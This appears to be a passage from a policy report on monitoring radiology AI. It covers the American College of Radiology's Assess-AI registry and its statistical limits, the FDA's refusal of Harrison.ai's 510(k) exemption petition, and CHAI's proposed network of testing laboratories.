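The College has several advantages as a checker. Its members know that a missed brain bleed is worse than a missed rib fracture, and that an alert is useless if it arrives after the radiologist has read the scan. It already accredits more than 38,000 machines and practices, and over 2,500 facilities have its data-sharing software, so it can reach far more hospitals than a new auditing firm could. It was also willing to fail a third of its mammography applicants at the first attempt.

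The American College of Radiology also exists to promote its members' interests. In its 2025 report, it called itself "the primary advocacy organization" for radiology. It took credit for recovering about $1.75 billion in Medicare payments for the specialty since 2021 and for stopping bills in 21 states that would have let other professions do more of radiologists' work. The surveys in which people preferred "independent experts" to companies and government included no questions about experts who also lobby.

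These interests matter most in deciding who may use AI. The practice parameter defines a qualified user as a licensed physician who could do the same task without the software, and the College has drafted model legislation on the subject. There is a good safety argument for this rule, since someone who cannot read a scan cannot tell when the software has misread it. But the rule also protects radiologists from competition. It would exclude a nurse practitioner in a clinic with no radiologist, however accurate the software, and any product that reads normal X-rays on its own. Trials should determine whether such uses are safe, and radiologists' income depends partly on the results.

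The College's commercial ties are a separate problem. It helps developers test products and apply to the FDA, lists the same products in its directory, and invites vendors to become partners in its registry. It has also asked the FDA to count participation in registries such as its own towards manufacturers' monitoring duties, which would bring the registry more business. None of this shows that the College has favoured a client, but it could be reluctant to offend developers that buy its services.

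Radiologists are liable for mistakes they make with AI, so they have good reason to want bad products exposed. The College is more likely to be too lenient with hospitals, where its members work, and too strict with software that might replace them. It is therefore better placed to measure a product's accuracy, which others can verify if it publishes the data, than to decide who should be allowed to use the product. The College sets the ARCH-AI criteria itself and no government body reviews how it applies them, unlike in mammography, where the FDA sets the standards and reviews the College's work every year.

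## The Assess-AI registry and performance after deployment

On 18 November 2024, the American College of Radiology (2024) launched Assess-AI, a registry that tracks how imaging AI performs in ordinary use. Hospitals send it their AI's results and their radiologists' conclusions, and learn how often the two agree and how this compares with other hospitals. Christoph Wald, a radiologist and a leader of the College, explained in Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms* that an AI tool's performance can drift even after it passes a hospital's tests, because radiology departments keep changing their scanners and how they use them.

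### From a scan to a statistic

The American College of Radiology described the registry's design in a 2026 article in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. According to the College's summary (2026), the registry measures how well the AI's outputs agree with labels that a language model derives from radiologists' reports.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for brain bleeds on head CT scans. For each scan, the hospital sends Assess-AI the AI's result, the text of the radiologist's report and technical data about the scan, such as the make of the scanner. The images stay at the hospital. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (2024) also requires the AI's manufacturer, model name and software version, so that analysts can see whether performance changed after an update. They can use patients' age, sex and race to compare performance between groups.

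A program called ACR Connect de-identifies the data at the hospital. It replaces the numbers that identify the patient, the examination and the doctor with codes that only the hospital can translate back, and it removes any personal details it detects in the report. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the date of the scan is the only protected health information that has to leave the hospital. The program can miss a name, so staff can preview the data before sending it, and the hospital remains responsible for any personal details left in the data.

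The College then uses a commercial language model, accessed through a secure Amazon service, to turn each radiology report into a "positive" or "negative" answer. It sends the model the report with a question written for the particular use, such as "does the radiologist report intracranial hemorrhage?" for brain bleeds. The companies that develop the language models do not receive the reports. The College calls the answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it, and acknowledges that language models can invent findings or be overconfident.

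Once each scan has a label, concordance is the share of scans on which the AI and the label agree. If both are positive for 40 of 1,000 scans and both are negative for 900, concordance is 94 percent. The other 60 scans are discordant. A discordant scan is probably a false alarm if only the AI flagged a bleed, and probably a miss by the AI if only the radiologist reported one.

Under the 2024 specification, the registry accepts only final reports and uses the first one it receives for each scan. If a radiologist misses a bleed, signs the report and corrects it the next day, the registry may keep treating the original report as correct.

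Every month, a dashboard shows the hospital's concordance beside the national rate for the same use and the same algorithm. Hospitals can also compare themselves with others of similar type, region and trauma level. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025), the chart includes a 95 percent confidence interval for the national rate. A hospital could easily misread this interval, because it describes the uncertainty in the national average and narrows as the registry grows. If the national rate is 94 percent over 50,000 scans, the interval extends about 0.2 points either side. But the rate at a hospital with 400 scans a month would vary by about 2.3 points either side through chance alone, so a result of 93 percent would fall outside the national interval and still be within the hospital's expected variation.

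### Uses, members and results so far

By 2026 the registry covered 12 uses:

- in the head and neck, bleeding, blocked large arteries, pressure on the brain, blocked drainage of fluid from the brain, and fractures of the neck
- in the chest and abdomen, clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs, fluid around the lungs, free air in the abdomen, and misplaced tubes
- bone age and breast density.

The registry's membership is harder to establish. The American College of Radiology told the FDA in December 2025 that 2,321 facilities were using ACR Connect, but that program also serves the College's other registries, so most of these facilities may send no AI data. The College's chief executive, Dana Smetherman, said in Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* that four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were signing contracts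 or setting up. The number of live systems has probably grown since, and one system can include many hospitals.

Hospitals pay $1,500 to $12,500 for the service, depending on how many radiologists and locations they have. Those new to the College's registries pay an additional one-time fee of $500. This is cheap compared with employing one data analyst.

The College does not appear to have published results on how well particular products perform. Its public accounts explain the method and list the uses. The best evidence on whether this kind of monitoring works therefore comes from hospitals that have built similar systems and from statistical analysis.

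### How many cases it takes to detect a decline

Suppose the AI's sensitivity for brain bleeds falls from 0.90 to 0.85. A hospital that sees 20 bleeds a month would expect the AI to catch 17 of them instead of 18, which nobody would notice. If the hospital uses a one-sided 5 percent test and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, the number of bleeds it needs is approximately

n = (1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 252

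The main statistical argument for a registry is that hospitals can collect enough cases sooner by pooling their data. A hospital that sees 20 bleeds a month needs more than a year. Together, 25 such hospitals see 500 a month and need about two weeks.

Pooling speeds up detection only when the hospitals share the problem, as they would after a faulty software update. If the AI deteriorates at just one of the 25, their combined sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.898, which looks normal. The affected hospital still has to wait for enough of its own cases to detect the decline. But it learns that the same version is working elsewhere, which suggests that its own scanners or patients are the cause. A hospital can detect a severe failure alone, because a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 takes only about 20 bleeds, or one month, to detect.

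Monthly checks also produce false alarms. If a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate is run on fresh data each month for a year, it has a 46 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm when the AI's performance has not changed. A hospital that monitors several products will get such alarms regularly. It can set a stricter threshold, but then it will take longer to notice a real decline.

Overall concordance changes little when an AI misses more cases of an uncommon finding. If 5 percent of scans show a bleed and the AI's specificity stays at 0.95, a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.85 lowers concordance only from 94.75 to 94.5 percent, because most scans show no bleed. Hospitals therefore need to look separately at the scans on which radiologists reported a bleed.

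### What wrong labels do to the figures

These calculations assume that the labels are correct. In practice the radiologist may be wrong, or the language model may misread the report. Let π be the share of scans that really show a bleed, Se and Sp the AI's sensitivity and specificity, and a and b the sensitivity and specificity of the labels. If the AI and the labels make their errors independently, then

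measured sensitivity = [π × Se × a + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)(1 − b)] / [π × a + (1 − π)(1 − b)]

The numerator is the share of scans with both a positive AI result and a positive label, and the denominator is the share with a positive label.

Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the labels are more accurate, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. If 10 percent of scans show a bleed, 10,000 scans give the following counts.

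| | Labelled as a bleed | Of these, flagged by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 950 | 855 |
| No bleed | 180 | 9 |
| Total | 1,130 | 864 |

Measured sensitivity is 864 / 1,130, or about 0.76, although the true figure is 0.90. Most of the gap comes from the 180 scans with no bleed that are wrongly labelled positive. The AI correctly leaves 171 of them unflagged, but the registry would count those 171 as misses.

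The distortion also depends on how common bleeds are. If the share of scans with a bleed falls from 10 to 5 percent, perhaps because the hospital starts scanning more patients with minor injuries, measured sensitivity drops from 0.76 to 0.66, even though the AI and the labels are as good as before. On the dashboard, this would look like serious drift.

Analysts can reverse the formula to recover the true sensitivity if they know how accurate the labels are, but a small error in the assumed label accuracy can produce a large error in the result. For example, if the labels' specificity were 0.99 instead of 0.98, measured sensitivity would be 0.83 instead of 0.76. Trends are more reliable than absolute figures, as long as the mix of patients and the method of labelling stay the same.

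### Language models as assessors

*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on how accurate the labels are in practice. It studied a commercial brain-bleed detector made by Viz.ai on 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals. The researchers gave nine language models the "impression" from each scan's report, which is the radiologist's summary, and asked whether it described a recent bleed. Eight were open-source models run on local computers, and the ninth was a private version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

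Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the impressions. They could not label 236 (14 percent) because the wording was ambiguous or incomplete. An impression that says only "no change", for example, is clear only to a doctor who has the previous report. On the other 1,490, the best open-source model found 85 percent of the bleeds and correctly ruled out bleeding in 72 percent of the rest. The smallest model did no better than chance. Some models also mistook scalp bruising for bleeding inside the skull.

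A registry's labels would normally be more accurate than these results suggest, because the radiologists deliberately concentrated on scans where the detector and the language models disagreed, which include most of the difficult reports. Flanders and colleagues contrast their findings with a study by Rohren and colleagues of 332,809 head CT scans from 37 practices. In that study, a check of 200 scans found that the language model had misread only one report and that none was ambiguous. The researchers had first tested the model on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*. However, the bleed-detection AI had flagged all 200 scans in the check, so it gives little evidence of how well the language model reads reports of bleeds that the AI missed.

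The choice of language model also changed how well the detector appeared to perform. Flanders and colleagues measured agreement between the detector and the labels with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the same scans, the detector scored 0.52 when GPT-4o alone supplied the labels and 0.57 when all nine models voted. Every hospital's figures could therefore shift at once if the College switched models. The College says it tests its prompts and models and monitors them over time. Whenever it changes models, it could also relabel a fixed set of old reports to measure how much of a shift comes from the labels.

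Language models, if used carefully, can extract details about a finding from a radiology report as well as whether it is present. Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o on 52,719 head CT reports to record the type, location, age and size of each bleed. A hospital could use such labels to check whether its AI misses mostly tiny bleeds or also large ones that need surgery.

### Radiologists who have already seen the AI's answer

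In the 14 hospitals that Flanders and colleagues studied, radiologists could see the AI's result when they dictated their reports. If the AI misses a bleed and the radiologist trusts its result and misses it too, the registry records an agreement. Suppose an AI misses 100 of 1,000 bleeds and radiologists overlook 40 of those 100. Its sensitivity measured against their reports is 900 / 960, or 94 percent, but its true sensitivity is 90 percent. The error would be largest in the hospitals that most need a warning, where radiologists trust the AI too much.

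The College accepts that automated labels can be flawed and wants experts to review discordant cases. Their review catches the language model's mistakes, but it cannot find bleeds that both the AI and the radiologist missed, because those scans count as concordant. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, proposed a better remedy in an interview with Hall (2026), in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*. Radiologists would review a sample of both concordant and discordant cases and extrapolate the results to the rest.

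Reviewing concordant cases takes a lot of work for what it reveals. In the example of 10,000 scans above, the AI and the label agree that there is no bleed on about 8,400. If radiologists re-examine 300 of these and find nothing, they can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 1 percent contain a bleed, so about 80 of the 1,000 bleeds could still have been missed. A hospital could reduce this uncertainty by sampling the scans most likely to contain a missed bleed, such as those of patients who returned within days with worse symptoms.

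Reviewers also need to judge scans without being influenced by earlier readings. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* examined a brain-bleed detector at a British company that reads scans remotely. Its 30 reviewing radiologists looked at the original scans before seeing the first radiologist's reports or the AI's output, and none reviewed their own earlier reports. This gives much stronger evidence than labels taken from the reports. However, only one auditor examined each scan, and the method costs too much to use routinely for every patient.

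Asking radiologists to rate the AI as they work is cheaper, but few do it consistently. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports that clinicians at one hospital rated only 14.9 percent of the AI's reports over 13 weeks. They approved of 78 percent of those they rated, but may have been more inclined to respond when something was obviously right or wrong. Labels taken from radiologists' reports cover nearly every scan without adding to the radiologists' work. These labels can help decide where to look more closely, but they are a poor basis for claiming that an AI is 94 percent accurate.

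### What agreement with a report cannot measure

Some AI outputs have no counterpart in a radiologist's report. If software estimates that a woman has a 4 percent chance of developing breast cancer within five years, the radiologist cannot confirm the figure by looking at the mammogram. Checking it requires following many such women for five years and counting the cancers. The College acknowledged this problem to the FDA, along with a similar one for measurements that would take a radiologist too long to repeat by hand. It plans to link the registry to hospitals' electronic records, which would eventually supply some of the outcomes. Until then, the registry suits yes-or-no findings and the few measurements that radiologists routinely report.

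Concordance also does not show whether an AI helps anyone. Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tested a brain-bleed detector from the company Aidoc on nearly 10,000 head CT scans. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, radiologists were less accurate with the AI than without it, and took longer to report scans that showed a bleed. A tool like this could have high and stable concordance for years, so a hospital must compare radiologists' work with and without it to find out whether it is worth having.

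Participation is also voluntary, so the national rate covers only hospitals that chose to join. These hospitals probably manage AI better than average, so a hospital that matches them may be doing well, but their results reveal little about hospitals that do no monitoring. Members could also leave out unfavorable cases, although the American College of Radiology tells them to submit records for every eligible patient except those from abroad, and the dashboards show scans with missing records. Selective membership matters less for detecting drift, since each hospital can compare its current results with its own past results.

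Hospitals may soon have another incentive to join Assess-AI, besides the ARCH-AI requirement and the credit that the College wants the FDA to give manufacturers. *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reported that the College's accreditation programme will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027 and will assess whether facilities monitor their AI continuously.

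### What a hospital does when performance falls

A fall in concordance could come from the AI, the scanner, the patients, the radiologists' writing style or the language model that reads their reports. Coombs and colleagues advise hospitals to set in advance the thresholds that trigger a review. Staff then open the discordant cases in the Forensics App, a program that runs inside the hospital and shows the scan, the report and the AI's output together. A reviewer decides whether the AI or the radiologist was right and can send the finding back to the registry.

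Sorting the cases by scanner and software version often narrows down the cause of a drop in performance. In an interview with Health Imaging, Bibb Allen gave the example of a portable X-ray machine with a built-in detector for collapsed lungs. If the detector gets worse on only one machine, the hospital might find that it had upgraded that machine's software. It could then fix the problem by changing a setting instead of replacing the AI.

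Tracking disagreement misses some problems. If a hospital renames a type of examination, the system that routes scans may stop sending those scans to the AI, and a scan the AI never processed cannot be counted as a disagreement. The College therefore recommends tracking failures and delays as well as accuracy. Flanders and colleagues did not record how many scans their detector failed to process. The College also recommends retesting after any major change in equipment or patients, such as the purchase of another hospital, before the figures fall.

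Once staff have confirmed a problem, they usually notify the vendor, whose contract may require it to make a repair. If patients are at risk, the hospital can return to an earlier version or switch the AI off. The College advises another period of testing before the AI goes back into full use. The hospital makes all of these decisions. The College cannot order it to act on a poor result from the registry, and the registry's rules include no penalty for ignoring one.

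Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a non-profit that evaluates medical devices, agrees with the College's practice parameter that hospitals should decide in advance who can intervene. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) points out that overriding one result, suspending the tool across a department and deciding that it is safe to restart are separate decisions, and that each needs someone responsible for it. Schabacker also doubts that requiring a doctor to glance at every image offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often doctors catch the AI's errors. ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop methods for evaluating AI devices in real use, and has begun collecting reports of AI problems from hospitals. Such reports can reveal a single dangerous failure long before it would affect a monthly average.

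### Who can see the results

Patients and the public cannot see a hospital's figures. A hospital that takes part does get a badge to show that it is measuring its AI. Staff need a login and their own organisation's permission to see the figures, and they cannot see another organisation's results. Members can also view a national dashboard, but it combines the data for all vendors.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Hospitals might not join if a month of poor results could be reported in the news or used in a lawsuit, and the figures are not accurate enough to rank hospitals fairly. A hospital with more difficult cases, or whose radiologists write vague reports, would look worse than it is. Public report cards in health care have also led some providers to avoid sicker patients.

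The case for secrecy is much weaker for products. A hospital choosing between two brain-bleed detectors would like to know how each performs at the hospitals that already use it, and the registry is collecting the data to show this. The College could publish results for each product and software version without naming any hospital, along with the number of scans and an estimate of the labels' accuracy. Vendors with poor results would object, and some of them are the College's clients. But buyers would have some protection against a product that works well in its maker's tests and badly elsewhere, and the registry would be useful to hospitals that cannot afford to join it.

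## The petition to replace FDA review with monitoring

Assess-AI measures products that the FDA has already cleared. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which sells radiology software, asked the FDA to let some makers skip clearance for new products and monitor them in use instead. The FDA refused in April 2026.

### The 510(k) route

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the software in this dispute belongs to the middle one, class II. Before selling such a product, a maker normally sends the FDA a premarket notification, known as a 510(k). The maker must then wait until the agency finds the product "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, according to an FDA notice in the Federal Register (2025). FDA staff compare the two products' purpose and technology and examine the maker's tests, but they do not test the software themselves. Most AI devices reach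 the market this way without a clinical trial, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a co-author of an analysis of 1,357 AI devices said that only 0.3 percent of cleared radiology tools had registered trials. FDA clearance is therefore evidence that a device is accurate, but seldom that it benefits patients.

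### What Harrison.ai asked for

The FDA may exempt a type of class II device from 510(k) review if it decides the review is not necessary for safety and effectiveness. Anyone can petition for an exemption, and by law the petition is granted automatically if the agency does not respond within 180 days. The deadline for this petition fell around 20 April 2026.

The petition covered software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, software that rates how suspicious an area is, software that does both, and triage software that alerts doctors to urgent scans. These products account for about 15 percent of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*. A maker with one cleared product could have launched others without a new review. Clearance for triage software would have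 covered only more triage software, but clearance for any of the other three types would have covered all three. A company with a cleared tool for marking spots on the lungs could have launched one that rates breast lumps without the FDA seeing the test results first.

In exchange, makers would have had to monitor performance after sale, let hospitals export the AI's results, make the instructions available inside the software and sell only to sites that trained their users. Existing rules on performance, quality control, complaints and recalls would still have applied, so makers would still have had to test their products, but with more freedom to choose how.

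### The case for an exemption

Much of the cost of a 510(k) comes from reader studies, in which radiologists interpret the same scans with and without the software. If 15 radiologists each read 300 X-rays both ways, the maker pays for 9,000 readings. The American College of Radiology told its members that the FDA commonly recommends these studies to show that software improves doctors' reading, although the regulations do not explicitly require them. Makers whose products check for many findings at once would save the most by avoiding these studies.

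Harrison.ai would rather test the software alone on images with known answers. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its reply to the refusal, it argues that this is enough because doctors routinely verify the AI's findings. But the Alabama study of a brain-bleed detector found that radiologists were less accurate with the AI than without it, which a test of the software alone could not have revealed.

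The petition also blamed the 510(k) route for limiting what makers offer in the United States. It claimed that makers often seek clearance for only a narrow part of a product, according to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (RealClearHealth, 2026) reports that Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software can identify 124 findings abroad but has US authorisation for five. The article discloses that the two doctors who wrote it know the company through board service and joint research. It also cites a review in which 97 percent of AI devices for eye disease were available in the European Union and 8 percent in the United States.

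These figures show that American doctors have fewer products to choose from, but not whether the missing products work. Europe, where private notified bodies assess devices, may accept weaker evidence. The company's better argument is the shortage of radiologists, which it says could reach 42,000 by 2033. A patient whose X-ray nobody will read until morning might be better off with imperfect software than with none. However, the petition limited use to people qualified to interpret the images without help, so clinics with no such person would have gained little.

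### Objections and conditions

The FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them opposing the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) warned that radiology AI can fail unnoticed, by missing a finding or delaying a diagnosis, whereas a broken machine is usually obvious. It also argued that systems for monitoring AI after sale were too undeveloped to replace review.

The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) pointed to older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Clinics adopted it widely before anyone had good evidence that it helped patients. Later studies found more false positives and no clear reduction in deaths. The example raises doubts about both approaches, since the FDA had reviewed the software before sale and monitoring took years to expose the problem.

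The American College of Radiology passed on its members' objections to the petition but did not ask the FDA to reject it outright. It proposed ten conditions in case the agency granted the petition. The main ones were:

| Concern | Condition |
|---|---|
| A maker could get an easy product cleared just to unlock the exemption for harder ones | The earlier clearance must be for the same type of software, with similar technology and a similar kind of scan |
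| The FDA's public summaries of new products would disappear | Makers publish a summary of each product, its monitoring plan and the results |
| Makers would choose their own product category | The FDA verifies the category when the maker lists the product |
| Makers would monitor themselves | Makers and hospitals take part in an independent national registry |
| Faults might go unnoticed | The FDA audits makers' monitoring, partly at random, and opens a new channel for reporting poor performance |

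The College's members also objected that the exemption would move work from makers and the FDA to hospitals, which are not paid specifically to validate or monitor AI. A large hospital might cover the cost itself, but most practices would have to rely on the maker's assurances.

The registry condition would have benefited the College directly. Makers could have sold exempt products only to sites that had signed a contract to take part in a registry for as long as they used the product, and the College gave its own registry, Assess-AI, as an example. Assess-AI was voluntary and had few live members, but it could have become compulsory for part of the market. Requiring a registry still has merit, because a maker that monitors its own product has an obvious reason to interpret the results favorably.

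### Why the FDA refused

The FDA answered on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page letter, which Carey describes in detail in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency's main point was that a clearance is a judgement about one device and does not establish that the maker is skilled at developing such products, or that the same methods would suit the next one. Images, expert readers and reference standards that are right for one disease may be wrong for another. Software that finds suspicious areas also needs a different test from software that rates an area a doctor has already found.

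The FDA supported this with its own records. Over several years, it had put on hold every 510(k) it eventually cleared under one of the product codes for this kind of software. The reasons for each hold included problems with the maker's performance testing or its results, and many of the makers already had a similar product on the market. Harrison.ai concludes instead that a standard every applicant fails at first is probably the wrong standard. The figure fits both views. A more informative figure would be how often a hold led the maker to improve the software rather than only do more paperwork.

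One of the usual criteria for an exemption is that users can readily detect harmful changes in a device before they cause injury, or that such changes would not materially increase the risk. The petition claimed that radiologists would notice errors by looking at the images. The FDA replied that doctors often cannot tell at that point whether the software is right. If it flags an area on a mammogram, for example, the doctor may need a biopsy to find out. The agency also objected that makers would decide how much monitoring a product's risks required, and the FDA would have no way to evaluate their plans.

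The FDA suggested predetermined change control plans as an alternative. In its original submission, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new 510(k). The agency finalised its guidance on the plans in December 2024, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*.

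A plan might let a maker retrain its collapsed-lung tool on images from new scanners, as long as sensitivity stayed above an agreed level. As Harrison.ai complains, a plan is much less useful to a company that wants to add a hundred findings, because the FDA would still want evidence for each. RSNA wants the plans to be mandatory, and wants both hospitals and makers to report to the FDA when a tool does not perform as expected.

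### Which errors monitoring would catch in time

Monitoring can catch problems that no review before sale could foresee, such as a faulty update, a bad installation or a new scanner that causes errors in the software. It is much less suited to finding that a new product was never good enough.

Suppose a maker claims a sensitivity of 0.90 for a finding and the true figure is 0.80. Detecting the difference with the same test as in the earlier examples takes about 69 patients who have the condition. If the condition appears on 1 X-ray in 10, a busy hospital sees that many patients within days. If it appears on 1 in 2,000, the hospital needs 138,000 X-rays, which takes nearly three years at 50,000 a year. A registry with 25 such hospitals would need about six weeks. In each case the software will have missed the condition in about 14 patients, twice as many as the maker's claim implied. A test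 before sale can use archived X-rays from 69 patients with the condition, so the software's misses don't affect anyone's care.

Positive labels taken from radiologists' reports are also less reliable for rare findings. If the language model wrongly reads 1 negative report in 100 as positive, a condition that appears on 1 X-ray in 2,000 will produce about 20 false labels for every real case. Assess-AI covers only 12 uses, so most of the 124 findings would have no registry.

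Monitoring that compares the AI's output with radiologists' reports is also best at catching the errors that do the least harm, because the radiologist has already corrected them. Triage software is an exception, since a late alert can harm a patient even if the radiologist's eventual report is correct. A tumour that both the AI and the radiologist miss may go undetected until the patient returns with symptoms. A false alarm that leads to a biopsy is discovered fairly soon, but only after the patient has had the biopsy.

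### Does one good product predict the next?

Experience probably helps a maker somewhat, because the maker learns how to collect images, hire expert readers and run a quality system. But a model's accuracy depends heavily on its training data and the task, and little of that carries over from mammograms to brain scans. Sensibly, the College would have counted experience with chest CT towards software for abdominal CT, but not experience with flat chest X-rays towards software for three-dimensional CT.

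The FDA said that the petition offered no evidence that one clearance predicts good work on later products, and the agency's own records of holds suggest that it doesn't. Recalls are weaker evidence. In the study that the American Hospital Association describes, publicly traded companies, which tend to be larger and more experienced, accounted for more than 90 percent of recall events, but they also sell more devices that could be recalled. A better test would compare successive products from the same makers on independent images. If the makers' rankings stayed much the same from one product to the next, that would support lighter review of the best makers.

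### Credit for joining a registry

In December 2025, when the FDA was asking how to measure AI devices in real use, the American College of Radiology made the more modest request that registry participation count towards makers' monitoring duties. This would not have removed any review before sale, so the reasons for the April refusal do not apply to it.

Makers may not need the regulatory credit. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, industry groups argued that existing quality rules already require makers to collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faults. 24x7 reported that the hospitals' association wanted the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and worried about the burden on rural hospitals. The arrangement may also be unfair, because hospitals pay the fees for Assess-AI but makers would get the regulatory credit.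 The FDA could reasonably require makers to share the cost, and could accept only registries that give it results for each product.

### Private reviewers before sale

The FDA can already delegate some review work to private bodies while keeping the check before sale. Under a programme Congress created in 1997, the maker of an eligible device can send its 510(k) to an FDA-accredited private reviewer. The maker chooses the reviewer and pays it instead of the FDA's fee. The reviewer recommends a decision, and the FDA then has 30 days to make the final one. For an ordinary 510(k), the agency aims to decide within 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the maker.

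Makers have used the programme for only a small share of 510(k)s. For years, FDA staff routinely repeated the private reviews, which removed much of the speed advantage and suggests that they doubted the quality of those reviews. In an agreement with industry that took effect in 2017, the agency promised to end routine re-review and to strengthen the training and auditing of reviewers.

A reviewer that depends on makers for its fees may be lenient, but the FDA limits the damage by keeping the final decision. But the programme would not have given Harrison.ai what it wanted, because private reviewers apply the same standard of evidence as the FDA.

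### FDA policy since the refusal

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on topics including monitoring. The paper would sort devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) broadly supported this approach. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for the year to September 2027 include drafting guidance on generative AI and finalising its 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their life.

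Some of the industry wants more regulation. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, part of Radiology Partners, has petitioned the FDA to clarify when general models that interpret medical images count as devices. Mosaic argues that a model designed and marketed for diagnosis is a device even if the buyer adjusts it before use, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*.

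The FDA is also paying outside organisations to develop measurement methods. In September it awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to test, using a million examinations, whether a "jury" of language models can grade AI-written radiology reports (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). On 3 December ECRI (2026) formally announced its own FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in hospitals. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards, whereas Assess-AI shows its results only to members. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so if the 12 months begin after that, the full results will not appear before spring 2028.

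## From testing laboratories to hospital certification in US health care

The American College of Radiology deals with one specialty, and it seems to have dropped its plan to test products centrally. At the end of 2023, Shah, Halamka and seven colleagues proposed central testing for all of medicine in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argued that guidelines for evaluating AI already existed, but the country had no public system for applying them. Several of the nine were leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), founded in 2021, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. Two were federal officials, Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology.

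### What the laboratories would have tested

CHAI planned a network of about 30 laboratories at institutions such as Duke, Stanford and the Mayo Clinic. A developer would submit a model, and a laboratory would run it on patient records from hospitals. According to CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI*, the laboratories would measure the model's accuracy overall and for different groups of patients, simulate its effect on a clinic's work, and have clinicians try it. The laboratories would also keep measuring its performance after hospitals installed it.

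CHAI would certify the laboratories against ISO 17025, an international standard for the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories, but would not test anything itself. It also wanted the laboratories to use confidential computing, which lets a model run on a hospital's records without the hospital seeing the code or the developer seeing the records. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reported that Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, promised a public registry of report cards.

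The group never settled who would pay. When about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas in October 2024 to discuss the plan, they were still asking who the laboratories' main customers were, who would pay for a test and how poorer hospitals would get the results, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Anderson was meanwhile telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

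Shah and colleagues had considered other arrangements, including laboratories run by the government, companies or individual hospitals. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* pointed out that small hospitals could not afford their own laboratories and that commercial ones run by large AI developers would raise ethical problems. Critics soon made much the same ethical objection to CHAI.

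### Rivals as examiners

Google and Microsoft were founding members of CHAI, and the Mayo Clinic, which employed some of its leaders, used more than 200 AI tools. Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican congresswoman from Iowa, told an FDA official at a House hearing that the arrangement "does not pass the smell test". John Halamka, the president of Mayo Clinic Platform, who co-wrote the *JAMA* article, had said that Mayo's laboratory tested both commercial algorithms and ones that Mayo had developed. A start-up could therefore have had its product graded by a competitor.

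CHAI responded that ISO 17025 and mandatory disclosures would control conflicts of interest. Disclosure would at least have let a start-up know if its examiner was a rival. With 30 laboratories to choose from, the start-up could have gone to another, but that choice would also have let a developer with a weak product look for the most lenient one.

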